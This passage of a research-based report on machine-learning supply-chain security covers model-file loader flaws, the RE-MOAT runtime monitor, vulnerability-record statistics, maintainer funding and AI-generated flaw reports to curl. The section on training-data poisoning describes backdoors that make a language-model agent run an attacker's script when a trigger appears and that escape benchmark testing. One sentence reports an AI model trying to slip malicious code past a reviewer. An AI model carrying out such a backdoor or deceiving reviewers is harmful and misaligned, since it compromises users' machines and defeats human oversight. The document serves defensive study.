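Google's security team at first declined to fix the third flaw and told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", it wrote. Keras's maintainers disagreed and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. Many users will not have the fixes, since Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones.

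The three Skops flaws are similar. Users must approve any unfamiliar object types before Skops loads a file, but in two cases the names Skops showed them differed from the ones it then used. Its maintainers have fixed all three flaws.

PyTorch's weights-only mode also had a serious flaw, which let attackers use a crafted file against the user's machine in versions up to 2.5.1 (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 fixed this. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, found that this attack takes effect when somebody uses the model, not when they load it, so a check that ends after loading would miss it. None of these flaws affected safetensors.

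People seem to trust these settings readily. For the earlier study, Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the subject was security. The participants rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about harmful code, off | Worried about harmful code, on |
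| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights-only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Some of this extra comfort is justified, because both settings block the simplest attacks. However, Keras's setting reassured people more than PyTorch's, although PyTorch's has the stricter design. The settings' names may be part of the reason. Of the 53 participants, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that runs scanners. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

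### Watching what a model does

The 2026 study by the same group tests a tool called RE-MOAT, which loads a model and records every request the process makes to the operating system. Loading a model should involve little more than reading its file and using memory. The researchers ran about 1,600 models to learn what normal loading and use look like, and compiled a list of 27 permitted actions. RE-MOAT treats any other action, such as contacting a server, as suspicious.

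The tool detected all 31 attacks the researchers tried, including attacks on the Keras and PyTorch flaws described above, even though it had no rules written for any of them. While building it, the researchers also found another way around Keras's safe mode, through one type of layer, that was not yet public.

They then ran it on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. That is about 1 in 3,400, close to the rough estimate of 1 in 3,100 given earlier for the whole hub.

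This approach can also miss malicious files. The researchers had to leave out 12% of the files they collected because those needed extra software to run. They monitored the hub files only while the files were loading, so an attack that starts when somebody uses the model would have gone undetected. Malware can also check whether it is being monitored and do nothing harmful if so, and RE-MOAT has no defence against this. The researchers know of no model file that has done this.

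### Harmful behaviour learned in training

All these defences look for code or its effects on the computer, so they can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights. An attacker can create such a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding documents to the model's training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

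With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest model learned from 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

At the old assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Their success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

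The size of a community dataset does little to protect a model trained on it. Someone who gets a few hundred documents past the dataset's curators may be able to plant a simple backdoor. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model steal passwords, because its backdoor only made models write gibberish, which is harmless and probably easy to learn. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them through filters. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

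Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear in normal work at Anthropic. For 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

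With 32 attempts allowed, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt gives a 92.7% chance of at least one success, by the formula used earlier for dependencies. The average success rate per attempt could be that low or much higher. Even 8% would be serious for an agent that many people use every day.

The attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor did. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%, based on a single training run at each level. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. They did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents. Larger models were easier to poison, with success on the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%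 across the three sizes. All three models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown whether the trend continues in larger ones.

A firm would be unlikely to find this backdoor by testing the model before using it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. None of the poisoned models ran the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks. The poisoned documents looked like normal technical writing, so they would also be hard to filter out of a dataset. The more practical defence is to check or restrict the commands an agent can run, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

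### Whether the test files resemble real attacks

The PickleBall and DITTO tests both used the same 82 malicious files from Hugging Face, which two earlier projects had found with scanners. The sample therefore leaves out malware that those scanners could not detect, so scanners in general probably look more effective in these tests than they are.

Many of the files also do little or no harm. When Digregorio and colleagues compared RE-MOAT with other tools on the PickleBall files, they set aside three that work only on Windows and found one with no malicious content. They judged 21 of the remaining 80 to be harmless, including 18 that did little more than print a message and one that crashed before it could do anything. Relabeling the files reduced the share of malicious files that RE-MOAT missed from 26% to zero.

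Either set of labels is defensible. A file that prints a message does no damage, but a firm would probably want to know that a model it downloaded was running somebody's code. The same disagreement may explain why DITTO did so badly with GPT-4.1-nano, since most of the 24 files it missed were demonstrations of this kind.

The samples are small as well. A tool that misses 3% of malicious files would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92 in the DITTO test, and a higher chance if many of the files use the same trick. The harmless files in that test may be unusually difficult, because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for most of them and had wrongly marked 21 as "unsafe". PickleScan's false-alarm rate might be lower on a random sample.

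The files that Liu and colleagues built are probably more sophisticated than most malicious models uploaded so far, because the team studied the scanners closely and most attackers do not seem to have needed to. Some of the 23 malicious models that RE-MOAT found simply ran operating-system commands or opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the machine. But attackers can read the same research, so a firm choosing a defence for the next few years should give more weight to the tests with purpose-built files. Those tests favour safetensors and restricted loaders over scanners.

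In a fairer test, researchers would freeze the scanners' rules, collect models uploaded afterwards, and have experts examine a random sample of those that pass. RE-MOAT's run on Hugging Face came closest, but its researchers examined only the 23 files it flagged, so nobody knows how many of the other 77,951 were malicious.

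## Vulnerability records: whether volunteer-run libraries have more flaws

Machine-learning software contains many accidental programming mistakes, which attackers can exploit without planting their own. Few of these mistakes have much to do with AI. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components from huntr, a site that pays people to report flaws in AI software. Five reviewers found that only 116 (4%) specifically concerned language models. Most of the others were types common in web applications, such as letting a visitor read files outside the intended folder.

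The public records can't confirm that libraries have more of these mistakes when their maintainers are unpaid and short of time, though that seems natural to expect. A naive reading of the records suggests that such libraries have fewer.

### Four common mistakes

Pickle rebuilds objects from stored or transmitted data, a process called deserialisation. It is as dangerous in messages between servers as it is in model files, and an attack through messages doesn't require the victim to download anything. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes such a flaw in vLLM. An optional integration with Mooncake, a system for moving data between model servers, used pickle on data from the network, so an attacker who could reach the server could run code on it without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0, but it affected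 only users who had turned Mooncake on.

Other services accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Ray, a framework made by the company Anyscale, spreads Python work over many machines. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes how a remote attacker can run code by submitting it to Ray as a job. Anyscale disputes that this is a flaw, because Ray's documentation limits its use to strictly controlled networks. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers found the problem in August 2023 and attackers have exploited it since September 2023.

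Ray 2.52.0 offered token authentication but left it off by default. In November 2025 the security firm VulnCheck filed a second record, NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), about that default. The CVE programme rejected it six days later because it conflicted with the first record and was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". A project can therefore keep a dangerous default out of the records by documenting it, even though this doesn't protect users who haven't read the documentation.

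Memory errors are common in numerical code, much of which is written in C or C++ for speed. These languages don't check that a program stays within the memory set aside for an array. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists one such error in TensorFlow, Google's training framework. After each step of a calculation on three-dimensional data, the code moved forward in memory by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels. If the two numbers differed, the result was wrong and the program could write past the end of the array. The fix replaced one variable name with another. Errors like this usually crash the program, but sometimes an attacker can use them to run code.

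Developers also copy flawed code from one project to another. In 2024 the security firm Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models, unpickled messages from anyone who could connect to it. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* (covered in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*, November 2025) traces nearly identical code through five more model-serving projects. The flawed file in one of them, SGLang, opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Because a copied file isn't a dependency, it doesn't appear in a list of a project's packages, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copy.

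Oligo also found thousands of servers on the public internet that used the same messaging system, ZeroMQ. Most uses of ZeroMQ have nothing to do with pickle, so that is a count of places to look rather than of vulnerable machines. (Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack.)

### What developers report

Official records cover only flaws that somebody has formally reported. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied developers' public discussions instead. They started from active models on Hugging Face, followed links to related GitHub projects, and collected 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. They labelled several hundred by hand, trained a small language model on those labels, and used it to pick out 312,868 discussions that seemed to be about security. Only 320 of these, about 0.1%, cited a CVE number.

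They then read a random sample of 753, after discarding 116 that did not concern security. They sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution, under four themes.

| Theme | Issues raised | Solutions raised | Most common type of issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Incompatible files, frameworks or packages |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 | Unsafe dependencies, mostly outdated versions with known flaws |
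| Model | 164 | 33 | Harmful or endless output |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Exposure of private data |

The definition of a security issue is very broad. The most common type, with 325 mentions, covers crashes and failures caused by mismatched software, which most engineers would call ordinary bugs. Unsafe deserialisation came up 85 times. The tiny share of discussions with a CVE number is therefore less alarming, because most of the others would not have qualified for one.

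The ratio of solutions to issues is 39% for software and 8% for data. These ratios don't reliably measure how many problems have a fix, because one discussion can raise several issues and a solution under one theme often addresses an issue under another. For example, developers discussing images altered to deceive a model proposed stricter checks on the program's inputs, which counts as a software solution. Many of the solutions are also only suggestions.

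The study doesn't report the share of problems with a usable fix, but its other figures give a range for the share of discussions that contained any solution. The most common type of solution, which includes updating or replacing a dependency, appeared in 23.6% of the discussions, and the percentages for all eight types add up to 82.1%. The share with any solution therefore lies between those two figures, and the share with one that works is presumably lower.

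The gap is so large that the shortage of solutions for models and data is probably real despite these problems. Developers can replace a flawed package, but few can repair a model that somebody else trained. Most developers in the sample worked around a model's flaws by rewording prompts or filtering the output.

### Known flaws in dependencies

Outdated dependencies are also common in the code that researchers publish with language models. Liu and colleagues studied package dependencies in 52 model repositories and found that 33 specified which versions to install. Of these, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

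That figure somewhat overstates the danger. A project that accepts any version of a package from 4.0 upwards counts as vulnerable if one version in that range has a flaw, even though pip would normally install the newest. The result for exact versions is more informative because pip must install the version specified, and 19.8% of these had known flaws. The code for StarCoder, a model that writes programs, pinned flawed versions of two packages, including transformers. A flaw still matters only if the program uses the faulty part of the package, and the researchers did not test whether programs did.

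Maintainers rarely went back to fix these specifications. Only 9 of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability. When maintainers did update a package for security reasons, the median delay after the repaired version came out was 11 days, and the longest was 502. That median covers only the few repositories that made such updates. Many of the others probably accompany a research paper whose authors have moved on to other work.

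### How long a patch takes

The time from a private report to a patch is hard to measure because the date of the report is often not public. Researchers have used several starting points, which lead to very different estimates.

| Study | What it timed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Publication of the flaw to repaired version, for the 28% of flaws repaired after publication | Median 25 days (15 for critical flaws) |
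| *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) | Report to repair, in two projects of the Apache Software Foundation | Median about 87 days, longest 1,842 |
| *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) | First flawed version to first repaired version | Average 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the package ecosystem |
| Liu and colleagues | First flawed version to publication of the flaw | Median 56.2 months |

*Open Source, Open Threats?* set out to measure how long repairs took after a flaw was published, but found that the patch often came out first. The patch also came first for 68.9% of the flaws that Liu and colleagues studied. Maintainers commonly keep a flaw private until the repair is ready, so a short gap after publication doesn't mean they worked quickly.

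The longer periods consist mostly of time when nobody had reported the flaw. Liu and colleagues compare their figure of 56.2 months with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally, and suggest that the packages behind language models get less scrutiny. That explanation is doubtful, because three heavily scrutinised packages (TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the automation tool Ansible) account for 71% of their 890 flaws. One TensorFlow release fixed 117 minor ones. When a team searches old code thoroughly, it finds old flaws, which raises the average age of the flaws on record.

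A project's release schedule also affects its patch times. Under its security policy, TensorFlow will generally group fixes into a quarterly release. A fix that just misses one release could therefore wait about 90 days for the next, regardless of how many engineers Google employs.

Liu and colleagues also found that 3.1% of flaws had no repair. Projects with unrepaired flaws had a median of 13,079 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), compared with 63,144 for projects with repaired ones. This fits the idea that neglected projects are slower to fix flaws. But popularity doesn't show whether a project has paid maintainers, and a project with 13,000 stars is not obscure.

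### Why TensorFlow has 432 records and scikit-learn has three

scikit-learn is a library of standard methods for finding patterns in data. It is community-maintained, though some employers pay people to work on it. CVELogic's *scikit-learn CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* shows three CVEs for it in total. The yearly figures in stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow* add up to 432 since 2019, or 144 times as many. Nobody should conclude that Google's engineers write code 144 times as badly.

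The number of recorded flaws R depends on four things:

R = L × d × s × r

Here L is the amount of code, d is the number of flaws per line, s is the share of flaws that somebody finds, and r is the share of those that get a record. Only d measures how well people wrote the code. Suppose TensorFlow had five times scikit-learn's code, five times the share of flaws found and five times the share recorded. (These values are illustrative.) Those factors would multiply the count by 125, and the two projects' flaws per line would differ by only

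144 ÷ 125 ≈ 1.15.

Size explains some of the gap between TensorFlow and scikit-learn, but not most of it. Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-cpu* counted 155,664 changes to TensorFlow's code by 4,307 people as of 2024. At TensorFlow's rate of about 2.8 CVEs per thousand changes, scikit-learn's three CVEs would correspond to about 1,100 changes, but it has had tens of thousands. The type of code also matters. TensorFlow has a much larger core in C++, where a wrong array size can corrupt memory instead of producing an error message, as it normally would in Python.

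TensorFlow's developers also searched for flaws themselves, and marked many entries in their 2021 and 2022 advisory lists "discovered internally". They often gave each affected operation its own record, even when the mistake was the same. One advisory describes a crash in the `SobolSample` function as another instance of a flaw that already had a CVE number. A project that grouped such cases would have a much shorter list for the same code.

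Projects also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. One of scikit-learn's three CVEs describes a crash that an attacker can cause by altering a saved model. According to GitLab's entry, the maintainers say this can happen only if an application misuses the library by changing a private value. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3175* (2026) describes a crash in TensorFlow that also requires an altered model, and TensorFlow's developers published an advisory for it. They probably wouldn't under their current policy, which treats an untrusted model as equivalent to untrusted code and accepts memory errors as security issues only if someone can exploit them through a normal, harmless model.

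TensorFlow's count fell from 164 in 2022 to 22 in 2023 and 1 in 2024. Code that old and large doesn't improve enough in two years to explain a 99% fall. The narrower policy may account for much of it, and the earlier searches had presumably found many of the easy flaws.

Even the year recorded for a flaw depends on the database. TensorFlow's developers fixed the altered-model crash in version 2.8.0, released in 2022, but OSV's entry for it dates from July 2026, as does *PYSEC-2026-3108* (2026), OSV's entry for a similar flaw. Yet stack.watch counted no new TensorFlow vulnerabilities in 2026. GitHub added 385 reviewed advisories to its database in 2019 and 5,256 in 2024. The number rose partly because GitHub covered more kinds of package and went back over old reports. A chart of advisories per year therefore partly reflects the work of the database's maintainers.

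A long list of vulnerabilities is also weak evidence of harm. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* reports that none of the 432 appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It counts public exploits for 260 of them, but many TensorFlow advisories include a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, and most of these exploits may be no more than that. Ray's job-submission problem has only one record, which is disputed, yet attackers were using it within about a month of its discovery.

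### One flaw in six projects

The copied code that Oligo traced allows a slightly fairer comparison, since six projects under different kinds of management had much the same flaw.

| Project | Who runs it | Response by November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Max Server | Modular, a start-up | Replaced pickle with another format |
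| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, as a research project | None |
| vLLM | PyTorch Foundation | Made an unaffected engine the default and left the old one as it was |
| SGLang | Community-maintained | Incomplete repair |

Three of the four company-run projects repaired the flaw, and neither of the two community-maintained projects fully did. With six projects, this difference could easily be due to chance. If the three repairs were distributed at random among the six, there would be a one-in-five chance that neither community project got one.

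vLLM's entry is also open to interpretation. Oligo lists the flaw as fixed, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. They had already turned it off by default, the flaw affected only an uncommon set-up across several machines, and the repair would have meant extensive changes. A well-paid team might have made the same choice. Microsoft's inaction has a likely explanation too, since companies often stop maintaining research code once the research is done. Whether anybody still had the job of looking after the code may have mattered more than who employed them.

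### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of volunteer maintenance on flaws or repair times. The Apache figures include no company-run group for comparison, and Liu and colleagues compared projects by popularity. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) compares the two groups within the project that develops the Rust programming language, but it covers how they contribute and how volunteers see their paid colleagues, not the security of their code.

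A better study would match libraries on language, size, age, number of users and how much untrusted data they handle. Researchers would classify each library by its hours of paid maintenance, since the label "volunteer" is too loose. They would then search a fixed amount of code from each one with the same tools and effort. AI models that find flaws have made such searches much cheaper. Reviewers who didn't know which project the code came from would judge the findings using one definition of a flaw. This would hold L, s and r roughly equal and leave d as the main difference.

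Researchers would need to find about 200 confirmed flaws in total, across two groups of libraries with equal amounts of code, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% difference in flaws per line at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the flaws were concentrated in a few libraries, as TensorFlow's record suggests they would be. The researchers could then report every flaw privately and time the repairs from the day of the report, which would make patch times comparable.

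Even in a matched study, paid projects might look safer for reasons unrelated to the money, because companies tend to pay for projects that are already important and well run. A funder with more good applicants than grants could address this by awarding the grants by lottery, then comparing flaws and repair times in the winning and losing projects two or three years later.

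## Surveys and funding records: the people who maintain the code

No funder appears to have run such a lottery, so the evidence on pay and security comes from surveys of maintainers, counts of who writes the code, and grant records. Most maintainers who answer surveys are unpaid, but company employees write most of the code in the largest machine-learning libraries. Many maintainers, paid and unpaid, now receive far more reports of flaws than two years ago because AI models have made flaws easy to find.

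### Who answers the surveys

The best-known figure on unpaid work comes from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to follow security practices and charged businesses for the result. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports the main finding of the company's mid-2024 survey of maintainers. Of the 437 respondents, 60% had considered quitting, according to Gooding (2024) in *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source*. Only about 12% could live on their open-source income, according to Lippert in *Many open source maintainers quit*. Respondents spent 11% of their open-source time on security, up from 4% in 2021, according to Tidelift's full report. For someone who spends ten hours a week on open source, that is a rise from 24 minutes to 66.

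In its previous survey, from late 2022, Tidelift (since bought by Sonar) asked maintainers why they leave projects. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% had quit at least one project and another 36% had considered it. The most common reasons were other priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile. Money may matter more than this ranking suggests, because a maintainer whose day job leaves no time for the project would probably choose "other priorities".

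If the 437 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 60% would be

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 437) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

But they chose to respond, and that could cause a much larger error. Suppose half of all maintainers are unpaid, and unpaid ones are 1.5 times as likely to answer. The survey would then find

(0.5 × 1.5) ÷ (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5) = 60%.

The survey could instead have understated the unpaid share. Tidelift could easily reach the maintainers it paid, and if paid maintainers were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true unpaid share would be 69%. Surveying more people in the same way would not correct this bias.

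These surveys also give the maintainer of a library with 50 users the same weight as a maintainer of PyTorch, so a firm can't use the 60% figure to estimate how much of its own stack depends on unpaid work. And because the surveys don't link maintainers' answers to flaws in their code, they can't show that unpaid maintainers write less secure software.

### Who writes the machine-learning libraries

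A few people do most of the work on many widely used projects. Census III, a study by Harvard researchers and the Linux Foundation, examined the open-source code inside commercial software. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits dans deux tiers* (2026) reports the study's finding that four or fewer developers made 80% of the commits (recorded changes to the code) in 64% of the most-used projects. This finding does not show whether those developers were paid.

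Employers pay for most of the work on the large machine-learning libraries. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers up to September 2022, when Meta gave PyTorch to the Linux Foundation. In all three, the commits split about 80 to 20 between employees of the company that ran the project and employees of other companies. (This doesn't give the share written by volunteers.)

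These libraries therefore depend heavily on one employer, which can move its engineers to other work. Transferring a project to a foundation may not change that quickly. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research that found IBM still dominated Eclipse Foundation projects long after it set up the foundation. PyTorch, however, now gets help from several companies. The PyTorch Foundation credits Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia with providing engineers and hardware for its automated tests, which it could not sustain alone.

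Many of scikit-learn's maintainers also have salaries. According to scikit-learn's *Institutional support*, the French public research institute Inria employed many of the core maintainers for a decade or more. In 2023 Inria spun off a company called Probabl, and all the core maintainers Inria employed joined as co-founders, most of them as full-time employees. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024), based on 25 interviews with scikit-learn's maintainers and funders, concludes that having several kinds of funder makes a project less dependent on any one.

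In *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries*, Liu, Zhang and Zou (2024) sorted 7,640 contributors to six libraries into four groups, based on how central they were and whether they worked mainly in or outside office hours. One group was core contributors who worked mainly outside office hours. Some of them may be volunteers, but salaried engineers also work in the evenings.

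Spreading the work over more people increases the risk that an attacker will steal an account that can change the code. The Linux Foundation's project dashboard, LFX Insights, lists 952 active maintainers with the right to merge changes to vLLM, and counts this in the project's favour. The number seems far too high for people who really review code, and may include anyone with some rights in any of vLLM's repositories. If each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of losing at least one would be 0.4% with four accounts and 61% with 952. A large project therefore needs rules that stop one stolen account from publishing anything. For a small project, exhaustion among maintainers is a bigger risk than stolen accounts.

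### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The best record of how AI affects a maintainer's workload comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. curl isn't machine-learning software, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports it receives.

In 2025, curl was paying rewards for reports of real security flaws, and people sent in convincing chatbot-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In a talk covered by LWN, lead developer Daniel Stenberg described the remedies that had failed. A form asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they answered honestly for only three or four reports. Banning people did little because they could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

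By April the junk reports had gone, but curl was receiving more reports than ever. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share that described a confirmed vulnerability at 15–16%, at or slightly above the 2024 level. Almost all the reports now involved AI. Ending the rewards presumably discouraged some of the junk, but the models were also improving, and curl's figures can't separate the two effects. In an informal poll, developers from many other projects reported the same trend. They included developers of Python itself and of urllib3, which many Python packages use to fetch data from the web.

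The volume kept growing. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg comparing May with the two previous years, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, gives the October figure.

| Period | Security reports to curl |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | About one every four or five days |
| 2025 | About one every two days |
| May 2026 | More than one a day |
| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day |

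That week in October led curl to change its policy, and since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public instead of keeping them secret until a repair is ready. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the repairs, but concedes that attackers will get slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The overload has thus made curl's users a little less safe, even though the reports are mostly accurate.

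Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, doubts that outsiders can help much. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that anyone can now use a model to find possible flaws, so the scarce skill is judging which ones are real. A maintainer has to trust a stranger before relying on their judgement, and building that trust also takes time. He also thinks secrecy is worth less than it was, since attackers can run the same models. If so, curl loses little by working in public, even if few people help.

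Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that curl's maintainers can't ignore the reports. No law forces an open-source project to fix flaws for its users, although the EU has put some duties on organisations that support such projects. But many of the flaws are real, and a few of the maintainers, including Stenberg, sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Because some maintainers are paid for this work, curl's difficulties with the reports can't be explained simply by a reliance on unpaid volunteers.

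Maintainers also have to deal with code that people write with AI. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of proposed changes were low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality. The survey question grouped low-quality and AI-generated changes together, so the estimate includes good patches written with AI. About a quarter of maintainers had no way of checking AI-assisted code, which is more worrying for security because an AI model has already tried to get malicious code past a reviewer.

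curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors paste in long AI-written explanations because they don't understand their own changes.

### How far AI helps with repairs

In late October, one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, a service from Anthropic that searches important open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November, curl received an email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be bugs with no security impact. They found that three others were not bugs and that the last was backwards, since following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

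Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something to fix, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what counted as a low-severity vulnerability.

Many reports came with a proposed patch. In some cases the patch was almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the repair. By 18 November, 11 of the 41 problems were still open, so the team had dealt with

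30 ÷ 13 days ≈ 2.3 problems a day.

In the busiest week of October, about ten reports arrived each day. Earlier in the year, around 15% of reports had been confirmed vulnerabilities and 43% ordinary bugs. At those rates, ten reports a day would contain about 5.8 problems to fix. If the team fixed 2.3 a day, the backlog would grow by about 3.5 a day, or nearly 50 in two weeks. The team could keep up with May's rate of just over one report a day. But Stenberg was already working longer hours than ever in May, and the maintainers "worked fiercely" on the November batch, so they probably couldn't sustain 2.3 fixes a day for long.

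Google has tried to automate repairs with an agent called CodeMender, which contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). That is a small number for several months, given that curl alone received 41 problems in one email, though most of those 41 were not security flaws and models have improved a good deal since 2025.

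Zorz summarises a 2026 paper that six authors wrote for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They argue that AI speeds up both finding and fixing flaws, but that a person still has to decide what goes into the official code. They add that when one component is repaired, every component built on it has to adopt the repair. If four packages depend on each other in a chain and each takes a week to adopt the new version below it, the last one is fixed after about a month, however quickly a model wrote the first patch.

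Maintainers use AI to reduce their workload. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four used it to help vet proposed changes, mostly to summarise them or look for errors in logic. Respondents who used AI estimated that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. But people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks, which often include security reviews.

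AI currently seems to add more work for maintainers than it removes, at least in projects as closely studied as curl, but this may not last. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that reports will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing (automatically feeding a program malformed input to see whether it crashes). Once models have found most of the old flaws, the remaining reports would mostly concern new code.

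### Who has paid for Python's security

The Python Software Foundation (PSF), which runs PyPI, depends for much of its security work on Alpha-Omega, a programme that passes money from large companies to open-source projects. OpenSSF announced Alpha-Omega's first commitment to the PSF, $400,000, which created a new security post. According to PyCon US's *Sponsor Presentations*, Alpha-Omega now supports Seth Larson, the security developer for Python as a whole, and Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer. The programme's funders include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Citi, Anthropic and OpenAI, several of which sell the models that people use to find flaws.

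In October 2025 the PSF, which spends about $5 million a year, turned down a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. The money would have paid for tools that check every package for malware when it is uploaded, instead of waiting for users to report a problem. The grant required the PSF to confirm that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. This condition covered all of the PSF's activities, and the government could have demanded back money it had already spent. The PSF considers supporting a diverse community part of its mission, and its board voted unanimously to withdraw.

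Three months later, Anthropic gave the PSF the same amount over two years. *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* quotes the PSF's plans for the money, which include much the same upload-checking tools. Willison notes that it will also support the PSF's general work, such as running PyPI and making community grants. The project survived the loss of the government grant, but it was delayed and had less money set aside for it. PyPI's defences depended on one company's decision to step in, which could easily have gone the other way.

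Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source infrastructure, is investing €86,000 in two narrower jobs, according to a summary on daily.dev. One is fuzzing the parts of Python that open tar and zip archives. This matters for machine learning because PyTorch's standard model files are zip archives and, as noted earlier, attackers can hide harmful pickle data inside archives. The other is creating a safer way to recover lost PyPI accounts, which should also make accounts harder for impostors to take over.

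### Pledges in 2026

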